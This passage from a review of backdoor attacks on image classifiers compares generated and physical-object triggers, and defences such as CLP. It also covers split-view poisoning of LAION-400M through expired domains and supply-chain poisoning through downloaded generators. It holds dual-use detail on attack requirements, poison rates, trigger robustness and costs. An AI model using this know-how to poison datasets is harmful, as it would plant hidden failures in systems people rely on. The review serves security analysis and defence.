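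The evidence on Nguyen and Tran's attack is better, because three groups tested it against defences that none of them had designed. Qi and colleagues and Xu and colleagues were presenting new attacks, so they had a reason to want older attacks to look weak, while the group behind the 2025 removal method had a reason to want older defences to look weak. Despite these opposing incentives, all three found that existing defences could reduce the attack's ASR to below 10%. Two of the groups tested CLP and got similar ASRs, 10.3% and 7.39%.

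Other comparisons agree less well. CLP reduced the ASR of the *BadNets* patch to 4.5% in the tests by Xu and colleagues, but only to 33.10% in the 2025 paper's CIFAR-10 tests. With WaNet, the ASR was 0.8% in Xu and colleagues' tests and 100% in the 2025 paper's, where clean accuracy also fell to 10.23%, about the same as guessing. Xu and colleagues normally poisoned 1% of the data, while the 2025 paper used 10%, which may explain some of the difference. Xu and colleagues also used *BackdoorBench*, whose shared programs make such tests easier to repeat.

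## How far laboratory settings match real training pipelines

Backdoor experiments usually assume that poisoned examples are already in the victim's training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, note that a very large literature makes this assumption, and ask whether an attacker could get such examples in. Attackers who use generated triggers also have to get the trigger into an input once the model is in use, and some of them can do that only with their own generator.

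### What each attacker needs

The table compares the main attacks, using one representative experiment for each. The last row comes from *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, 2026), which uses real objects as triggers and no generative model.

| Attack | What the attacker must know or control | Share of data altered | Training images | Must the test input pass through the attacker's generator? |
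|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN blends (Turner and colleagues) | Some training images | 1.5% to 6% of target class | 50,000 | No, the attacker adds a patch |
| VAE images (Lee and colleagues) | Several participants in joint training, and a few hundred labels | 1% of whole set | 50,000 | No, but the attackers must still supply part of the input |
| Latent shifts in faces (Han and colleagues) | A similar collection of faces, or a guess at which facial features are rare | 2.78%, base not stated | 48,000 | Yes |
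| InvLBA (Xiang and colleagues) | The victim's original images and, in the main tests, its architecture | 20% of target class | 5,000 | Yes |
| Input-aware triggers (Nguyen and Tran) | The whole training process | Almost every image at some point | 50,000 | Yes |
| Hidden message (Li and colleagues) | Images and labels | 10% of whole set | 100,000 | Yes |
| VSSC (Wang and colleagues) | Images and labels | 5% of whole set | About 20,000 | No, a real object also works |
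| GCB (Xu and colleagues) | Labels, and a view of the images | 0.5% of whole set | 50,000 | Yes |
| Data-Chain Backdoor (Lu and colleagues) | A generator that the victim downloads | 5% of whole set | 100,000, half of them synthetic | Not for the fixed patterns |
| Physical objects (Dao and colleagues) | Training images, photographs of the trigger, the victim's architecture | 0.2% to 0.3% of whole set, 10% of target class | About 10,000 to 12,000 | No |

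In a small dataset, an attacker needs few poisoned images to reach a high poison rate. For InvLBA, 20% of the target class was about 100 images, but on the full CIFAR-10 it would be 1,000.

### Uploaded files and live cameras

To use a latent trigger, an attacker has to make the test image with the generator and submit the file to the victim model. This is possible wherever people upload files, such as profile pictures. A live camera sends its image straight to the model, so the attacker cannot encode the scene, shift its latent code and decode it again.

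This kind of trigger is well suited to attacks on forged-face detectors, because an attacker has to generate the fake portrait anyway and adding the shift takes little extra work. InvLBA is less suitable when the attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular photograph, because Stable Diffusion partly redraws the picture as it adds the trigger.

Han and colleagues used a broad smile as a trigger, which a real person could reproduce in front of a camera. They measured the attack success rate only on generated faces, so it is unknown whether a real smile would activate the backdoor. Even if it did, the attacker would gain nothing, because a detector should label a photograph of a real person "real" anyway.

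An attacker could also print a picture containing the trigger and hold it up to the camera. The trigger would then have to survive printing, photography and whatever processing the victim applies to its images.

### What resizing and compression do to fine patterns

Shrinking a picture averages neighbouring pixels. If a faint pattern raises one pixel by 4 and lowers the next by 4, halving the picture's size cancels the two changes, but a smile that covers hundreds of pixels remains visible at the smaller size.

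JPEG compression has a similar effect. It represents each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a mixture of coarse and fine waves, then rounds the strength of each wave, usually in larger steps for the finer ones. With a step of 40, a strength of 12 rounds to 0 and a strength of 90 rounds to 80.

In two sets of tests, altering the images weakened subtle triggers more than conspicuous ones. In the defence tests by Han and colleagues, shrinking images weakened WaNet's slight warping but not the smile trigger. Wang and colleagues printed and photographed triggered images to test an attack meant to make an object detector report aeroplanes everywhere. The attack success rate of the hidden-message trigger fell from 83.73% to 10.50%, while that of an added lemon fell only from 81.46% to 79.83%.

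Two of their results are less clear. In face matching, the hidden-message trigger's ASR fell only from 89.10% to 78.24% after printing. But the stripes and the slight bending scored 48% to 49% on the same test even before printing, so an attack with little effect may score nearly 50% there. On dog images, the bending still had an ASR of 76.19% after printing, but that model recognised only a third of the clean prints, so many of the apparent successes may have been ordinary errors.

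Some of these tests also compress images more than websites usually do. Wang and colleagues set JPEG quality between 1 and 30, on a scale that normally runs to 100. Faint triggers may therefore survive an ordinary upload more often than these results suggest.

The timing of the processing also matters. In the tests above, the researchers distorted only the test images, after the model had already learned the trigger. A victim who shrinks every training image may erase a fine pattern before the model can learn it. The attacker can prepare for this, as Lu and colleagues did by training their trigger to work after blurring.

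Data augmentation during training is a weaker obstacle, at least for triggers that aren't confined to one corner. Han and colleagues trained their detectors on crops that kept 70% to 100% of each picture, and the latent triggers still worked.

The main experiments on InvLBA do not compress or resize the images. The trigger may be fairly robust to these changes because it already survives Stable Diffusion's decoder, but this needs to be measured.

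### Real objects as triggers

A physical object is the obvious trigger for a system that uses a camera. Dao and colleagues imagine an employee who wears a particular pair of sunglasses so that a face-recognition system misidentifies him as the chief executive. The attacker adds faint noise to 26 to 30 correctly labelled pictures of the target person, changing each colour value by at most 16 out of 255, so the sunglasses never appear openly in the training data.

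The attacker computes the noise by matching gradient directions, much as Souri and colleagues did, but here the gradient to match comes from mislabelled photographs of the employee in sunglasses. If $g_p$ is the gradient from the altered pictures and $g_s$ the gradient from the mislabelled ones, the attacker minimises

$$1 - \frac{g_p \cdot g_s}{\|g_p\|\,\|g_s\|},$$

which is 0 when the two point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

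The table gives the ASR when the victim starts from a published model and retrains all of it. The other two columns show dirty-label attacks, one using photographs of the real object and one using a digital picture of the object pasted into the training images.

| Trigger | Faint noise, correct labels | Real photographs, false labels | Pasted picture, false labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 99.1% | 99.5% | 17.3% |
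| Fake beard | 100.0% | 100.0% | 59.5% |
| Tennis ball | 75.3% | 73.0% | 26.6% |
| Phone | 61.5% | 56.4% | 1.2% |

The pasted pictures did badly because a model can memorise a fixed picture, whereas a real tennis ball varies in size, angle and lighting. Wang and colleagues found that drawing objects into the training images with a diffusion model gave a higher ASR on photographs of real objects than pasting them in did.

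The ASR figures for the faint noise are probably somewhat high, because Dao and colleagues computed the noise from half of the trigger photographs and then tested on all of them. If every photograph from that half succeeded, the ASR on the others would be about 51% for the tennis ball and 23% for the phone. Each attack also covers only one source class, such as one employee or cats, which is easier than moving every class to the target.

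The attacker also has to know the victim's architecture. With the tennis ball and 20% of the target class poisoned, noise computed on a ResNet-18 had an ASR of 81.5% on another ResNet-18 but at most 0.4% on three other architectures. Computing the noise on all four at once raised the ASR to between 37.2% and 93.7%, but this doesn't show how well the attack works on an architecture the attacker didn't include. InvLBA transferred much better between architectures.

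Dao and colleagues tried 15 defences, and most failed. Two filters removed some poisoned pictures but often removed many clean ones too. A method that repairs the finished model worked well.

### Buying a share of a public dataset

Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Whoever controls an address can change the picture after the list's creators have checked it. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. The easiest way to do it is to buy expired web domains.

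"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" calculates that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The dataset is a list of links to about 400 million captioned images, so anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can choose what its links return. To see whether anyone still downloaded images from such lists, the researchers bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and recorded the requests. They served no images, but counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

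Researchers simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. By replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the set, they made a model misclassify one chosen image in 60% of cases. This did not test backdoor triggers, which have to work on many images. Although the captions stay fixed, an attacker can in effect create a false label by putting a picture of a dog under a caption about a cat.

A clean-label attacker would find it much harder to poison a large share of a class on the web than in the laboratory. Expired domains hosted 0.71% of LAION-400M's images. If those images are spread evenly over subjects, an attacker who bought all of these domains would control less than 1% of a typical class, while Xiang and colleagues poisoned 20%. The attacker could do better with a rare subject whose pictures are hosted on a few cheap domains.

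Dataset owners can stop split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. Six of the ten datasets adopted such checks after Carlini and colleagues contacted their maintainers. The checks also reject pictures that a website has resized or re-encoded, so users lose some good data. They don't help against an attacker who posted the poisoned pictures before the owners collected them.

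### Evidence of real attacks

Carlini and colleagues wrote that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset. They looked for signs of one by searching for domains whose owner and images had both changed. In one dataset of about 3 million images, the only clear match belonged to a domain reseller that had replaced the images with advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M.

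The search could easily have missed an attack. About 183 million pictures in LAION-400M, spread over 4.2 million domains, had changed since the dataset's release, but the researchers examined only a few thousand of those domains. They also counted a picture as changed only if its similarity to the original fell below 0.99 on an automatic measure, and a faint trigger might not lower the score that far.

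The evidence on generated triggers comes from experiments on models that the researchers trained themselves, none of which is a confirmed attack on a deployed system. A lack of reports is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a backdoored model passes its owner's tests, and when a trigger does work, the owner sees one wrong answer among many ordinary mistakes. A company that found a backdoor might also not disclose it.

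Such attacks may be rare, however. Someone who wants a detector to accept one fake face can often alter the face until it fools an unpoisoned detector, without tampering with the training data months earlier.

Official bodies treat the threat as plausible. The US standards institute NIST published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks. According to an OECD summary, it lists poisoning among the attacks on predictive systems, such as classifiers, and supply-chain attacks among those on generative systems, along with the limits of the defences against each. The Data-Chain Backdoor belongs in both groups because the attacker tampers with a generator to reach a classifier. However, an attack's inclusion in the taxonomy doesn't show how often it occurs.

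### Suppliers, labellers and downloaded generators

Laboratory assumptions about what an attacker knows and controls are hardest to justify for an outsider who posts images online and hopes someone collects them for training. Such an attacker rarely knows the victim's architecture, can't choose the labels and can supply only a small fraction of the images in any class.

The same assumptions are ordinary for a supplier. A company hired to enlarge a small dataset in the way Xiang and colleagues describe receives the original images and produces most of the finished dataset. The 100 poisoned images are therefore only a quarter of what it delivers for the target class. The labeller in GCB also sees the images as part of the job.

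A poisoned generator requires even less of the attacker, who needs no contact with the victim. Lu and colleagues estimate that adapting Stable Diffusion takes about an hour, while training a similar model from scratch takes hundreds of hours of processor time. People would still have to choose the attacker's version over the original.

How far such an attack could spread depends on how many classifiers are trained on synthetic images. Lu and colleagues call the practice widespread and cite studies of skin disease and object detection, but give no figure. Users have the most reason to add synthetic images when real ones are scarce. In one of their tests, the user had five real images per class and added 800 synthetic ones, so more than 99% of the training set came from a generator the user could not easily check. The added images raised clean accuracy by more than 10% even when the generator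 carried a backdoor.
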